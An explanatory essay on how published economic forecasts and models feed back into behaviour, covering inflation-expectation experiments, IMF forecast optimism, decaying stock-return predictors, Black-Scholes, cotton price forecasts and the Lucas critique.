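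Italian firms also treat inflation as bad news. Every quarter, the Bank of Italy surveys about 1,000 firms with at least 50 workers. From 2012 it told a random two thirds of them the latest inflation rate before asking what they expected. *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele, 2018) uses this random split to estimate what firms do when their expectations change. The firms were told recent inflation rather than a forecast, so the experiment tests only how they form beliefs and act on them.

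When the inflation rate in the message was one point higher, firms raised their own forecasts for the next year by 0.57 points. A firm that expected one more point of inflation raised its prices by an extra 0.2 points a quarter later, and this effect disappeared over the following two quarters. A year later, the firm had about 1% fewer employees. Such firms had also become more pessimistic about the Italian economy, which may explain the job cuts. The version published in 2020 found that they also reduced their capital.

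From late 2014 the European Central Bank's interest rate was about as low as it could go. During that time, firms that expected higher inflation raised their prices more than before and no longer cut jobs. They could not expect the bank to offset inflation with higher rates as usual, so inflation looked more like a sign of strong demand. An estimate of how firms react to expected inflation under one policy may therefore be wrong under another.

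The Italian estimates are open to dispute. In *Does Information about Current Inflation Affect Expectations and Decisions?*, Rosolia (2021) argues that the usual statistical method probably does not isolate the effect of expectations, because some of its assumptions fail in a model where firms pay a cost whenever they change a price. The evidence on borrowing is mixed. The first study found that firms with higher inflation expectations drew more heavily on their credit lines. In *Inflation Expectations and Corporate Borrowing Decisions*, Ropele, Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2022) found that such firms did not want more loans overall, but replaced long-term loans with short-term ones.

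### Who is listening?

The researchers in all these experiments made sure that people saw the message, but outside experiments many people never do. In August 2020 the Fed announced a major change of strategy. After a period of inflation below 2%, it would aim for inflation somewhat above 2%. For *Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues surveyed US households every day around the announcement. Only a minority said they had heard any news about monetary policy, and that share rose very slightly and fell back within days. Those who had heard the news were no better than others at identifying the new strategy.

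People respond when such information reaches them. In *Forward Guidance and Household Expectations*, Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues gave various messages to more than 25,000 Americans. Messages about interest rates in the current and next year changed expectations strongly. But the effect of a single message doesn't last. In the 2018 experiment, the Fed's inflation forecast lowered expectations by 1.1 points at first, by about 0.2 points after three months and not at all after six. Many people had forgotten what they read. A central bank publishes a new forecast every quarter, so its regular readers get a reminder before the effect has gone.

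A weak reaction in an experiment can also mean that people already know the news. *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know* (Weber, Candia and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments repeated in several countries as inflation rose. Households and firms followed inflation news more closely as it rose, and they reacted less when researchers told them about inflation or monetary policy. If a researcher tells a shopkeeper when inflation is low that the central bank expects 2% inflation, she may change her own forecast. When inflation is high, she may already have heard the bank's forecast on the radio and changed her prices, so hearing it again from the researcher has no further effect. The experiment would then find a small reaction in the year when people reacted more to the published forecast.

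### Economies in a laboratory

People in a survey react separately, and their spending is too small to affect one another's jobs or prices. Some economists study what happens when everyone sees the same forecast by building a small artificial economy driven by people's expectations. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen (2020), in *Coordinating expectations through central bank projections*, did this with 168 students in 24 groups of seven. In each period, every student forecast the next period's inflation and output gap, the difference between output and its normal level. Students earned more when their forecasts were more accurate.

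A computer took the students' median forecasts, added a random change in demand and calculated current output, inflation and the interest rate from a simple version of a standard central bank model. With the numbers used in the experiment, the equations imply that current output rises by about 0.6 points for each extra point of output the group expects next period, and current inflation rises by about 0.95 points for each extra point of inflation it expects.

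Six groups saw no projections from the computerised central bank, and the others saw one of three kinds:

| Projection | How the bank calculated it | Effect on the students |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation and output | Assumed rational expectations | Forecast errors fell, and students kept trusting the bank after it made mistakes |
| Interest rate | Assumed rational expectations | Helped when changes in demand were small; with larger ones, students went back to extrapolating from the past |
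| Inflation and output | Assumed that people extrapolate from the past | Inflation varied more, and trust fell as the bank's errors grew |

The bank made matters worse when it published projections that assumed people extrapolate. Economists had expected these to be more accurate than the rational projections, since many people do extrapolate. But many students copied them, and others anticipated this and forecast even higher inflation. Inflation then rose because it responded almost one for one to the students' forecasts. The rational projections led students who would have extrapolated to expect inflation to return to normal, which helped it do so.

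The effect on disagreement among the students is less clear. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen report in the main text that the rational projections of output and inflation brought the students' forecasts closer together, but they say in the abstract that all the projections increased disagreement about inflation.

Another laboratory study, *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, compared single-number projections with projections that also showed how uncertain the central bank was. Students who saw the uncertainty made larger errors and trusted the bank less. They also trusted projections much less in a version of the experiment where other people's forecasts didn't matter. This suggests they used a projection mainly to guess what everyone else would expect. A survey that shows a forecast to one household at a time leaves out that reason for following it.

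Laboratory experiments cannot measure b for a real economy, because the experimenters choose the equations that turn expectations into output and prices. Italian firms that expected one more point of inflation raised their prices by only 0.2 points, compared with 0.95 in the students' economy. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one firm's price increase can lead its customers and rivals to raise their prices too. But the gap is a reason to be wary of taking the slope from a standard model.

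### Optimists at the IMF

A published forecast can also have a delayed effect, which experiments lasting a few months would miss. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes growth forecasts for its 189 member countries, and many governments use them to plan their budgets. *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (Beaudry and Willems, 2018) examined these forecasts from 1990 to 2016. On average, the IMF's forecast for the following year was too high by 0.58 percentage points. Defining a recession as any year in which output per person fell, the IMF predicted only 258 of 1,094 recessions a year ahead. It also predicted 198 recessions that never came. Some of these predictions may have been warnings that governments acted on and others plain mistakes, but the count doesn't show which were which.

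It is hard to tell whether optimistic forecasts cause recessions, because a recession makes the earlier forecast look optimistic. If a drought ruins a harvest, growth falls short of the forecast and the country may enter a recession, though the forecast caused neither. Beaudry and Willems therefore needed a source of optimism that was unrelated to such events.

They found one in the IMF's staff rotation. A mission chief leads the IMF's team for a country and helps to decide its forecast, and moves to another country after some years. Some chiefs are consistently more optimistic than others. If a chief had worked on Albania, Rwanda and Thailand, for example, Beaudry and Willems estimated the chief's likely optimism about Rwanda using only the errors in the forecasts for Albania and Thailand, so nothing that happened in Rwanda could affect the measure. They then tested whether countries that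 happened to get an optimist had more recessions later. They had data on 475 chiefs who had led teams for more than one country.

Countries with overly optimistic forecasts were more likely to suffer a recession a few years later, according to both this paper and the version published in 2022. The main reason seems to be debt. Governments, firms and households borrow against income they expect, and struggle to repay when it doesn't arrive. A summary by the American Economic Association gives the example of Portugal, where the government and the private sector borrowed heavily in the early 2000s because they expected European integration to bring growth.

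The method assumes that the IMF doesn't send optimists to countries that are heading for trouble. This is plausible, since hardly anyone can predict which countries those are. It also assumes that a mission chief's optimism affects the economy only through the forecast, which is more doubtful. Mission chiefs discuss budgets and debt with governments, and an optimist may press less hard for restraint. The chief's private advice, rather than the published forecast, could therefore have caused some of the later recessions.

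Optimism can have the opposite effect at first. Beaudry and Willems cite several studies of cases in which statisticians overstated US output and later revised the figures down. The overstated figures raised economic activity for a while. So b may be positive for growth next year and negative for growth three years ahead. A forecast of 4% growth in each of the next three years could make 4% growth more likely in the first year and less likely in the third.

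### A rough slope

For a forecast of growth over the next year, the effect on output can be estimated by multiplying four quantities: the share of people who hear the forecast, the change in their expectations, the change in their spending, and the share of that spending in total output. The table does this for a forecast one percentage point higher than people expected. The first column uses middling values for households, and the second uses values near the top of the range consistent with the experiments. The third column assumes how firms' investment responds, because none of the experiments above gave firms a growth forecast.

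| | Households, middle case | Households, strong case | Firms, assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who hear the forecast | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Change in expected growth, in points | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Change in spending per point of expected growth | −0.8% | −1.7% | +2% |
| Share of this spending in output | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Change in growth, in points | −0.03 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

The 20% and 50% in the first row are also guesses, because the survey evidence supports only "a minority". The middle figure of 0.3 for households allows for people reacting less to a newspaper article than to a number a researcher shows them. The negative sign on household spending comes from the euro-area experiment and could well be wrong, since the Americans who expected a recession planned to spend less. The table also treats every change in spending as lasting all year, which probably exaggerates the effect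 of a single forecast.

Adding the middle case for households to the figure for firms gives about 0.07. Spending also becomes other people's income, and they spend part of it. If this raises the total effect by half, the slope is about 0.1. A fair range for normal times might be −0.3 to 0.4, though this is a judgement, not a confidence interval. Much of the width comes from not knowing how firms respond. If four fifths of firms heard the forecast, almost fully believed it and changed investment by 3% for each point, they alone would add 0.4 before any knock-on effects.

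A slope in this range is small enough for ordinary growth forecasts to remain useful after publication. Even with a slope of 0.4, people's reaction would add an error of only 0.2 points if the forecast were half a point below what they expected, and 0.8 points if it were two points below. Both are well under the typical forecast error of about two points. The slope is also well inside the range in which repeatedly publishing the last outcome as the next forecast would lead to the correct forecast.

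This estimate leaves out financial traders, governments and central banks, which can all react much faster and more strongly than a household. If a finance ministry cuts taxes whenever the official forecast falls, b could be large and negative even if nobody else reads the forecast.

The estimate may also fail in a crisis, when people follow economic news closely and watch what others do. Suppose nine tenths of firms hear a forecast, nearly all of them believe it, and each point of expected growth changes their investment by 4%. With the same knock-on effects as before, firms alone would bring the slope to about 1, so growth would move about as much as the published forecast. A central bank could then not reduce its error by adjusting the forecast. If people already expected what the bank privately forecast, any number it published would come true, including a deep recession. No experiment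 has measured the slope under such conditions, and few central banks would agree to run one.

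## What happens to price forecasts that traders and farmers can use?

Suppose a research firm with an excellent record announces that a company's shares, now trading at $100, will be worth $110 in a month because the company is about to win a large contract. Investors who believe this will want to buy at $100 and won't sell at that price, so the price rises at once. If investors expect to earn 1% a month for holding a risky share, they will keep buying until the price reaches about $108.90, because $108.90 plus 1% is about $110.

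The share will still be worth $110 next month, so the firm was right about the price level. But someone who reads the announcement that evening can no longer earn 10% from it, because nearly all of the rise happened within minutes. The information about the contract is still useful because it is now part of the share price. A bank deciding whether to lend to the company can see from the price that investors expect good news, even if the bank has never heard of the research firm.

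Buying a company's shares does little to help it win a contract. If there is no contract, the price will fall back when the company reports its sales, so an unfounded forecast of this kind can fulfil itself only for a while.

Real markets absorb news at about this speed. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, some of whom work at firms that develop AI for trading, gave AI models the company news that was out by 9:15 a.m., shortly before the New York market opens. They removed the companies' names and asked how each share would perform. From January to July 2026, the answers of three commercial models had a correlation of about 0.075 with price moves between the previous close and the opening. That is small, but it could be worth money to someone trading hundreds of shares. The correlation was about zero for price moves after the opening, which a reader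 of the morning's news could still have traded on.

The models may have had an unfair advantage, because they were released after the period ended and could have learned how some shares had moved. Even with the names removed, they identified the right company from four options in 62 to 74% of cases. They still could not predict what happened after the opening.

### Forecasting methods that wear out

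A method for predicting prices can lose its value in the same way as a single forecast. If shares regularly rose on Fridays, traders would buy on Thursdays to profit from it, and the rise would move to Thursday. Other traders would then buy on Wednesday, and the pattern would soon disappear. Timmermann and Granger (2002) argue in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* that stable patterns "will self-destruct when discovered by a large number of investors".

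Keeping a forecasting method secret helps only up to a point. A trader who buys $10,000 of shares every Thursday will hardly affect the price, but a fund that buys $10 billion will push it up and lose much of its own profit. Other traders can also see the price rise, so using a private forecast in financial markets partly reveals it.

This makes old data a poor guide to how well a method will work. A method that predicted prices well in the 1980s, when few people knew about it, may fail now that many do. Timmermann and Granger point out that such changes also complicate tests of whether markets are efficient, since the tester has to work out what an investor could have known and profitably traded on at the time.

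AI may have recently made one such method less profitable, though the evidence is weak. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate news headlines about 4,123 American companies as good or bad for the share price. They calculated how much a trader would have earned by buying after good news and selling after bad. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment divided by how much the returns vary, fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024.

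Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that prices improved as more investors used language models. But the largest drop came between late 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. The first figure also covers only three months, so it could be high by chance.

### Someone has to pay for the research

If prices immediately reflected every useful forecast, nobody would have a reason to make one. Suppose a fund spends $1 million a year on analysts who study the steel industry. If share prices already reflect everything the analysts could discover, the fund is wasting its money and should dismiss them. But if every fund dismissed its analysts, nobody would be studying steel companies, and their share prices would stop reflecting how well they were doing, so a fund that hired one good analyst could make a large profit.

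In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices must stay slightly wrong. In their model, funds hire analysts until the profit from correcting prices just covers the cost of the research. They call the result "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

In the model, other investors can try to save the $1 million by watching the price and copying the fund, but this works only partly because prices also move for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects. A pension fund may sell its steel shares to pay pensions, and someone watching only the price could mistake this for bad news about steel.

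Taxpayers can fund a public simulation of the economy, so it doesn't have to earn back its cost in the market. But publishing its results reduces what private researchers can earn by finding the same information, so some of them may stop looking. If the simulation's results were then wrong, fewer people would be able to notice.

### What happened to 97 published patterns

Finance journals have published hundreds of patterns that seemed to predict which shares would do best. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) used publication dates to see what happened to 97 predictors from 80 studies. One of the best known is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well.

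For each predictor, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares it ranked highest and selling short the fifth it ranked lowest. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if their price falls.

| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 0.582% | – |
| After those years but before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
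| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

The falls in the last column allow for differences between the predictors, so they don't exactly match the averages.

McLean and Pontiff can use the middle period, which lasted almost five years on average, to separate the effect of luck from the effect of trading. If researchers test a hundred useless patterns, about five will pass the usual statistical test by chance, and those five are the most likely to reach a journal. Their returns will vanish in new data whether or not anybody reads the article. Trading prompted by an article can reduce a real pattern's returns only after traders have read the article.

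McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the first fall, of 26%, as the most luck could explain. Luck may explain less than that, because some traders read drafts before publication. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to traders who learned of the pattern from the published article.

Other evidence suggests that trading reduced the returns. After publication, investors traded the shares in these portfolios more, and short selling increased more among the shares that the predictor ranked lowest than among those it ranked highest. Returns fell less when the shares were risky or expensive to trade, which would have discouraged people from exploiting the pattern. Some of the returns remained, as one would expect if traders stop when the remaining profit no longer covers their costs.

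It is harder to show that journal publication caused the fall, because trading also became much cheaper over the same decades, as it moved to computers and American exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar. Traders might have found and exploited the patterns without reading any articles. McLean and Pontiff checked for this by removing every change that affected all predictors in the same month, and still found a 53% fall after publication.

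*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) makes a better comparison, between published predictors of stock returns and predictors found by a computer search. The search used no theory. It went through 29,000 accounting ratios and selected those that had predicted returns in the same years as each published study. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original returns and the ones from the search kept 51%. Publication can't have made much difference if the predictors from the search faded about as much.

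This comparison isn't perfect, because many of the computer's patterns resembled published ones. A trader who had read that companies that invest heavily tend to have poor returns might have acted on several of the ratios at once. But Chen and colleagues also found that a general drop in returns after 2004 could account for the whole decline, except among the minority of predictors that the original articles had explained as a reward for risk. Their estimate is imprecise and conflicts with McLean and Pontiff's check, which used data only up to 2013.

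Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, studied 241 patterns in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States, although traders in other countries can read the same journals. They suggest that patterns are harder to exploit elsewhere. In an earlier draft, Jacobs and Müller (2017) estimated the American decline at 60%, close to McLean and Pontiff's figure, but thought part of it reflected a general trend over time.

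*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a paper on the investment firm CFM's website, gives more weight to luck. It reports that the year of publication explains 30% of the variation in how much the performance of published patterns fell. Both luck and trading could explain this, since later researchers had tried more patterns and later traders had more money to exploit them. The other important factors, such as the number of operations needed to calculate the predictor, suggest that researchers had fitted their methods too closely to accidents in the old data.

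McLean and Pontiff's 32 points therefore look less like a minimum than they did in 2016. The decline is clear, at least in the United States. In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) examined about 200 published patterns. The median return was 0.48% a month up to 2005, but after 2005 it was 0.07% among roughly the 3,000 largest companies, before trading costs. They conclude that the patterns were real but that investors' trading has since largely eliminated them. Little is left for someone who reads about the patterns now, though splitting the data at 2005 can't show whether investors learned of them from journals.

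### A formula that changed the market it described

Traders can also make a published model more accurate by using it. An option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. In 1973, the year an options exchange opened in Chicago, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. For an option to buy a share at today's price, when interest rates are close to zero, it gives approximately

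option price = 0.4 × share price × volatility × √(years left)

Volatility measures how much the share price typically moves in a year. If a share costs $100, its volatility is 20% and the option has three months left, the option should cost 0.4 × $100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = $4.

In *An engine, not a camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how traders used the formula. The title contrasts a model that changes markets with one that only records them. Early option prices in Chicago often differed a good deal from the formula's. Black sold sheets of calculated prices, which traders carried onto the floor of the exchange. If the formula priced an option at $4, they bought it at $3 and sold it at $5. This pushed prices towards $4, so the formula became more accurate because people believed it. Part of the improvement may have come from lower trading costs, which fell during those years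 and which the formula assumes are zero.

*On Performativity* (Brisset, 2017), a discussion of MacKenzie's work, says the Black-Scholes option-pricing formula was successful on the Chicago exchange from 1973 to 1987. By 1987, large investors were using the same mathematics for portfolio insurance, which meant selling more shares as prices fell to limit their losses. This works for one pension fund because its sales barely affect the market. When many funds do it, their sales push prices down and oblige them to sell again. The formula assumes that prices move smoothly and that investors can always trade without affecting them. On 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day.

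Economists still disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. Share prices also collapsed in countries where hardly anyone used it, so it cannot be the whole explanation. But the crash permanently changed option prices. A trader can use the formula to calculate the volatility that would justify an option's price, and every option on the same share with the same end date should imply the same volatility. Before the crash, the implied volatilities were roughly equal. Since then, options that protect against a large fall have cost much more than the formula implies. For a $100 share, an ordinary option might imply a volatility of 20%, while one that pays only if the price drops below $80 might imply 30%.

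In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use the title word for cases in which using a model "can itself create phenomena at odds with the model". A model's good record doesn't prevent this. It encourages more people to use the model, and their trades can then become large enough to break its assumptions.

### Farmers who expect last year's price

Farm prices are easier to forecast publicly, because a crop takes months to grow. Suppose the price of a perishable crop, in dollars a bushel, depends only on the harvest, q, in millions of bushels:

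price = 20 − q

Each extra bushel costs more to grow, since farmers have to use worse land. They plant enough to grow q million bushels, where q is the price they expect in dollars. If they expect $6, they plant enough for 6 million bushels.

If farmers always expect last year's price, and last year's price was $6, they harvest 6 million bushels and the price rises to $14. The next year they expect $14 and harvest 14 million bushels, and the price falls back to $6. The price keeps alternating between $14 and $6, so the farmers' forecast is wrong every year.

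After a year at $14, an economist who knows how farmers think could correctly forecast a price of $6 in private. But if the economist published that forecast and farmers believed it, farmers would plant only 6 million bushels and the price would be $14. A public forecast of $10 would be correct, because farmers would plant 10 million bushels and the price would be 20 − 10 = $10. In the terms of the 1954 theorem, 10 is the fixed point.

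This forecast is still useful after everyone has read it. If growing the last bushel costs $1 for every million bushels planted, farmers' profits average $26 million a year while the price swings and $50 million when it stays at $10. Consumers lose an average of $8 million a year when the price is steady, because when it swings they gain more from the glut in one year than they lose from the shortage in the next. The forecast therefore makes farmers and consumers together $16 million a year better off.

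Not everyone has to believe a published forecast for it to become more accurate. Suppose that after a year at $14, half the farmers plant for the forecast price of $10 and the other half still expect last year's price. The harvest is 12 million bushels and the price falls to $8. Over the next three years, the price is $11, $9.50 and $10.25. The forecast is wrong by $2 in the first year, but its error halves every year after that.

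The example's weak point is its assumption that farmers keep making the same mistake. A farmer who noticed the swings could plant more after years of low prices and less after years of high prices, and would earn more than the neighbours. If enough farmers did this, the swings would stop without a forecast, just as shares would stop rising on Fridays. The economist John Muth used such a market in 1961 to argue for rational expectations. A public forecast is therefore most useful for crops whose growers have little other information.

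### Why Congress banned cotton forecasts

In September 1927, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) forecast that cotton prices would drop over the next few months, and they did. Skelly and MacDonald, in *USDA's Cotton Price Forecasts*, say that legislators believed the forecast had triggered a wave of selling. Congress held hearings, and from 1929 the law banned the department from publishing any cotton price forecasts.

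The forecast could not have had the effect it has in the farm example, because farmers had planted the cotton months earlier. Cotton also keeps well in a warehouse, so its price can react to news much as a share price does. Suppose cotton cost 20 cents a pound in September and, without a forecast, would have fallen gradually to 17 cents by December. A credible forecast would make most of this fall happen sooner. A farmer who would have sold in October for 19 cents might then get only 17, and the mill that bought the cotton would pay 2 cents less.

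Farmers could therefore have had good reason to be angry even if the forecast was right. The timing was also bad, since American farmers sell much of their cotton in the autumn and winter. But a fall in price after the forecast doesn't show that the forecast caused it, because the department may have predicted a fall that was going to happen anyway.

Despite the ban, USDA economists made cotton forecasts for internal use. Townsend (1987), in *This Was a High-Powered Instrument That Sent its Projectile to the Vitals*, compared those made since 1964 with futures prices, which traders agree on today for cotton to be delivered later. A futures price is in effect a public forecast that traders revise all day. The two were about equally accurate, and Townsend concluded that publishing the department's forecasts would have given traders little new information. If so, publishing them would also have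 done little harm, though this does not show how much traders knew in 1927.

An attempt to change the law failed in 1978–79, and the ban lasted until Congress passed a new farm act in 2008. The National Cotton Council's *Revision to US Cotton Table in USDA's June 10 WASDE Report* (2008) announced that the next monthly report would include a cotton price forecast, the first in 79 years.

The department had to start in another falling market. Between June and December 2008, it cut the midpoint of its forecast range from 65 to 46 cents a pound, which Skelly and MacDonald think was probably the largest six-month drop since its committee began forecasting. This time the cause was obvious, because a worldwide recession had reduced demand for textiles. The committee also uses futures prices to make its forecasts, so the forecasts were partly following the market down.

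### Why output is different

Traders can move a share price in seconds, but firms need months to change how much they produce. Suppose a public simulation convincingly shows that house building will fall by 10% next year. Shares in building companies drop the same afternoon, and anyone who reads the results the next day is too late to profit by selling. The houses will still go unbuilt next year, so the forecast of house building can remain roughly right. Builders may react by cutting back further, but the evidence on households and firms suggests that such reactions to growth forecasts are usually modest.

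Readers also use the two kinds of forecast differently. A trader gains from a price forecast by acting before other people do, and as traders race to do this, they remove the predicted change. A brickmaker uses a forecast of house building to decide how many bricks to make, and the forecast is still useful if every other brickmaker has read it. It may even be more useful, because the others are then less likely to make too many bricks.

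In the example of the $100 share, the only forecast of next month's return that would still be correct after publication is the normal 1%. That forecast does not help anyone choose shares. A finance ministry, however, can use a correct public forecast of 1% economic growth to estimate how much tax it will collect.

Some prices, like output, react slowly to a published forecast. Most shops change their prices only occasionally, and people can't stock up on services such as haircuts when a forecast says they will cost more next spring. An inflation forecast can therefore stay informative for months after publication. House prices are somewhere between consumer prices and share prices, because buying and selling a house is slow and expensive. Some quantities other than prices react as quickly as share prices do. If depositors believe a forecast that a bank will face a run next month, they will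 start withdrawing their money now.

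## Do a model's rules still hold when policy is based on them?

Shoppers who learn to wait for the next sales tax cut are responding to the policy, even if they have never heard of the finance ministry's model. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that such responses can make the model's equations wrong. This is now known as the Lucas critique.

His best-known example was the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. The large statistical models of the time contained such a relation, and simulations with them implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation.

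Suppose unemployment, u, actually depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected:

u = 6 − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

A baker expects all prices to rise by 2%. When bread sells for 4% more, the baker concludes that people want more bread and hires an assistant. If the baker had expected all prices to rise by 4%, the baker would have had no reason to hire anyone.

Inflation has stayed close to 2% for many years, and everyone expects 2%. An economist fits a line to the data from those years and finds that unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation. The line fits extremely well, and it implies that 4% inflation would permanently reduce unemployment to 5%. The government therefore raises inflation to 4% and keeps it there. The table shows unemployment in the following years, depending on how people form their expectations.

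| Year | Economist's fitted line | People close half the gap each year | People expect last year's inflation | People believe an announcement of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| 2 | 5% | 5.5% | 6% | 6% |
| 3 | 5% | 5.75% | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 5% | 5.88% | 6% | 6% |

Unemployment returns to 6% in every case, and inflation is now twice as high. If the government then cuts inflation back to 2% while people still expect 4%, unemployment rises to 7% until they adjust their expectations.

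People react this way because of prices in the shops, not because of a published forecast, so keeping the model secret would not help. The ministry could adjust its forecast for the public's reaction and correctly predict 6% unemployment, but the policy would still have failed.

Publication does affect how quickly people adjust. If the government announces a 4% inflation target and people believe it, unemployment never falls. But a believable announcement helps when the government wants to lower inflation to 2%, because people expect the lower rate at once and unemployment never reaches 7%.

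### Good forecasts, bad advice

A forecaster could use the fitted line throughout this episode without making large errors for long. If people close half the gap each year, the forecast for the second year is 5% and the outcome is 5.5%. The forecaster adds the missing half point to the next forecast, which is wrong by a quarter of a point, and the error after that is an eighth. Lucas observed that professional forecasters did much the same, and often ignored data from before 1947 even though in textbook statistics more data is better. He considered their short-term forecasts a success, but objected that this was no evidence that their models could predict the effects of a new policy.

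Lucas rejected the hope that people adjust slowly enough for the models to guide policy for at least a few years, calling it "both false and misleading". Some reactions are immediate, and even a slow reaction does harm that the government should take into account before it adopts the policy.

The critique also applies when people's reactions strengthen a policy. One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for companies that buy machinery. Economists had estimated its effect by assuming that companies would regard it as permanent. But governments often want a temporary credit, so that companies invest during a slump. A company that expects the credit to disappear next year has a reason to buy next year's machines now. Lucas calculated that a credit introduced about every five years, and lasting a year on average, would raise the stock of machines that companies want about 4.5 times as much as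 the usual method implied. He noted that the true figure was probably lower, because he had assumed that companies could install all their new machines within a year.

Even the 0.5 in the unemployment equation can change. The baker cannot tell whether a surprising price reflects demand for bread or a rise in all prices, and must judge from experience. In Lucas's model, if surprises in general inflation are typically as large as changes in the price of bread relative to other goods, the baker attributes half of any surprise to demand for bread. If a more erratic policy doubles the size of inflation surprises, that share falls to a fifth. The 0.5 would then become 0.2, and two points of unexpected inflation would reduce unemployment only to 5.6%.

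Lucas concluded that economists can hope to predict how people will respond to a lasting policy if people understand it, but not how they will respond to a series of unexplained decisions. If policymakers want to forecast how citizens will respond, he wrote, they "must take the latter into their confidence". Lucas thought an informed public would be easier to predict, which is almost the opposite of Morgenstern's worry about publication.

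### What if everyone already knew the model?

Lucas needed a way to calculate what people would expect under an untried policy. He used rational expectations, an assumption that Muth (1961) had introduced for single markets in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*. Muth proposed that firms' expectations match, on average, the predictions of the relevant economic theory. If the theory predicted prices much better than firms did, someone who knew the theory could make money by trading or selling forecasts until the advantage was gone.

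Muth pointed out that under rational expectations, a public prediction would have "no substantial effect" unless it contained inside information. The people in the model already expect what the forecaster will tell them. A model with rational expectations therefore cannot be used to measure how much harm publication does, because it assumes there is none.

Muth's assumption is weaker than it is often made out to be. It allows individual firms to be badly wrong, as long as their mistakes mostly cancel out, and Muth did not claim that firms solve equations, predict perfectly or all agree. But it still requires people to know a lot, calculate well and agree to a large extent.

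The survey experiments showed that people often don't know even the published forecasts. Their mistakes don't always cancel out, either, since the typical American in Roth and Wohlfart's survey was far more pessimistic than the typical professional forecaster. Muth's argument is more convincing for wheat dealers, who lose money when they are wrong, than for households, who rarely lose anything by misjudging national output.

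The calculations can also be too hard. *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* (1979) criticized economists for being "strangely vague" about how people could arrive at rational expectations. Competition drives out firms that forecast badly only if firms can afford to forecast well. In *Rational Heuristics?* (2020), Dosi, Napoletano and colleagues built a simulated economy, so they know every rule in it. They still doubt that they could predict one firm's sales next period better than a simple rule of thumb would. Each firm's sales depend on inventions, loans and wages throughout the economy.

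Agreement may be the most demanding requirement. In the farm example, $10 was the right price to expect only if everyone expected it. When half of the farmers still expected last year's $14, the price was $8. To forecast correctly, the other half would have needed to know how many farmers were mistaken and what price those farmers expected. Their forecast would then have been about $8.67. If several forecasts could come true, as with the bank that could face either 10 or 100 withdrawals, people can all know the model and still not know which outcome the others expect.

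None of this refutes the Lucas critique. Only the last column of the unemployment table requires people to foresee the new inflation rate. In the other two, people learn fairly crudely from experience, and the economist's line still fails.

### Attempts to measure the damage

Economists have found little direct evidence that the Lucas critique matters. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, examined every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found almost none that supported the critique with data. They also tested an equation for how much money people in Britain hold, and rejected the critique in that case.

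The usual test checks whether the equation describing people's behaviour changed when policy changed. If the equation stayed the same, the economist concludes that the Lucas critique does not apply. *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Lindé, 2001) tried this test on data from an artificial economy in which the critique was known to be important. With samples as small as economists normally have, the test could not reliably detect it. The lack of evidence in the published articles may therefore be due more to the weakness of the test than to the critique being unimportant in real economies.

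Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, asked whether a policy change as large as the Federal Reserve's around 1980 would make a model that ignores expectations unreliable. Economists generally agree that the Fed began to respond more strongly to inflation around that time. By one estimate, it raised its interest rate by about 0.8 points for each point of inflation in the 1960s and 1970s, and by about 1.5 points after 1987.

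Rudebusch simulated economies in which people look ahead and know the central bank's rule. Each simulation had 30 years of quarterly data under an early rule and 30 years under a later one. He fitted a simple model, based only on past data, to each half and tested whether its equations had changed. Even if nothing had changed, the test would wrongly detect a change in 5% of simulations. Across the economies and policy changes he tried, it typically detected one in about 6%, and never in more than 16%. Equations estimated from the two halves were also similar enough that a policymaker would have drawn much the same conclusions from either. The main exception was an economy in which spending responds very strongly to interest rates.

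Rudebusch objects that Lindé used a type of model that fits real booms and recessions poorly, and described policy in terms of the money supply, which is hard to interpret for much of the period. But his own reassuring result is also limited, because he left out changes in the average inflation rate a central bank aims for. He acknowledged that these would have an obvious effect of the kind Lucas described. The move from 2% to 4% in the unemployment example is such a change. Once people expect 4%, the correct line changes from u = 7 − 0.5 × inflation to u = 8 − 0.5 × inflation, with the same slope but a constant one point higher.

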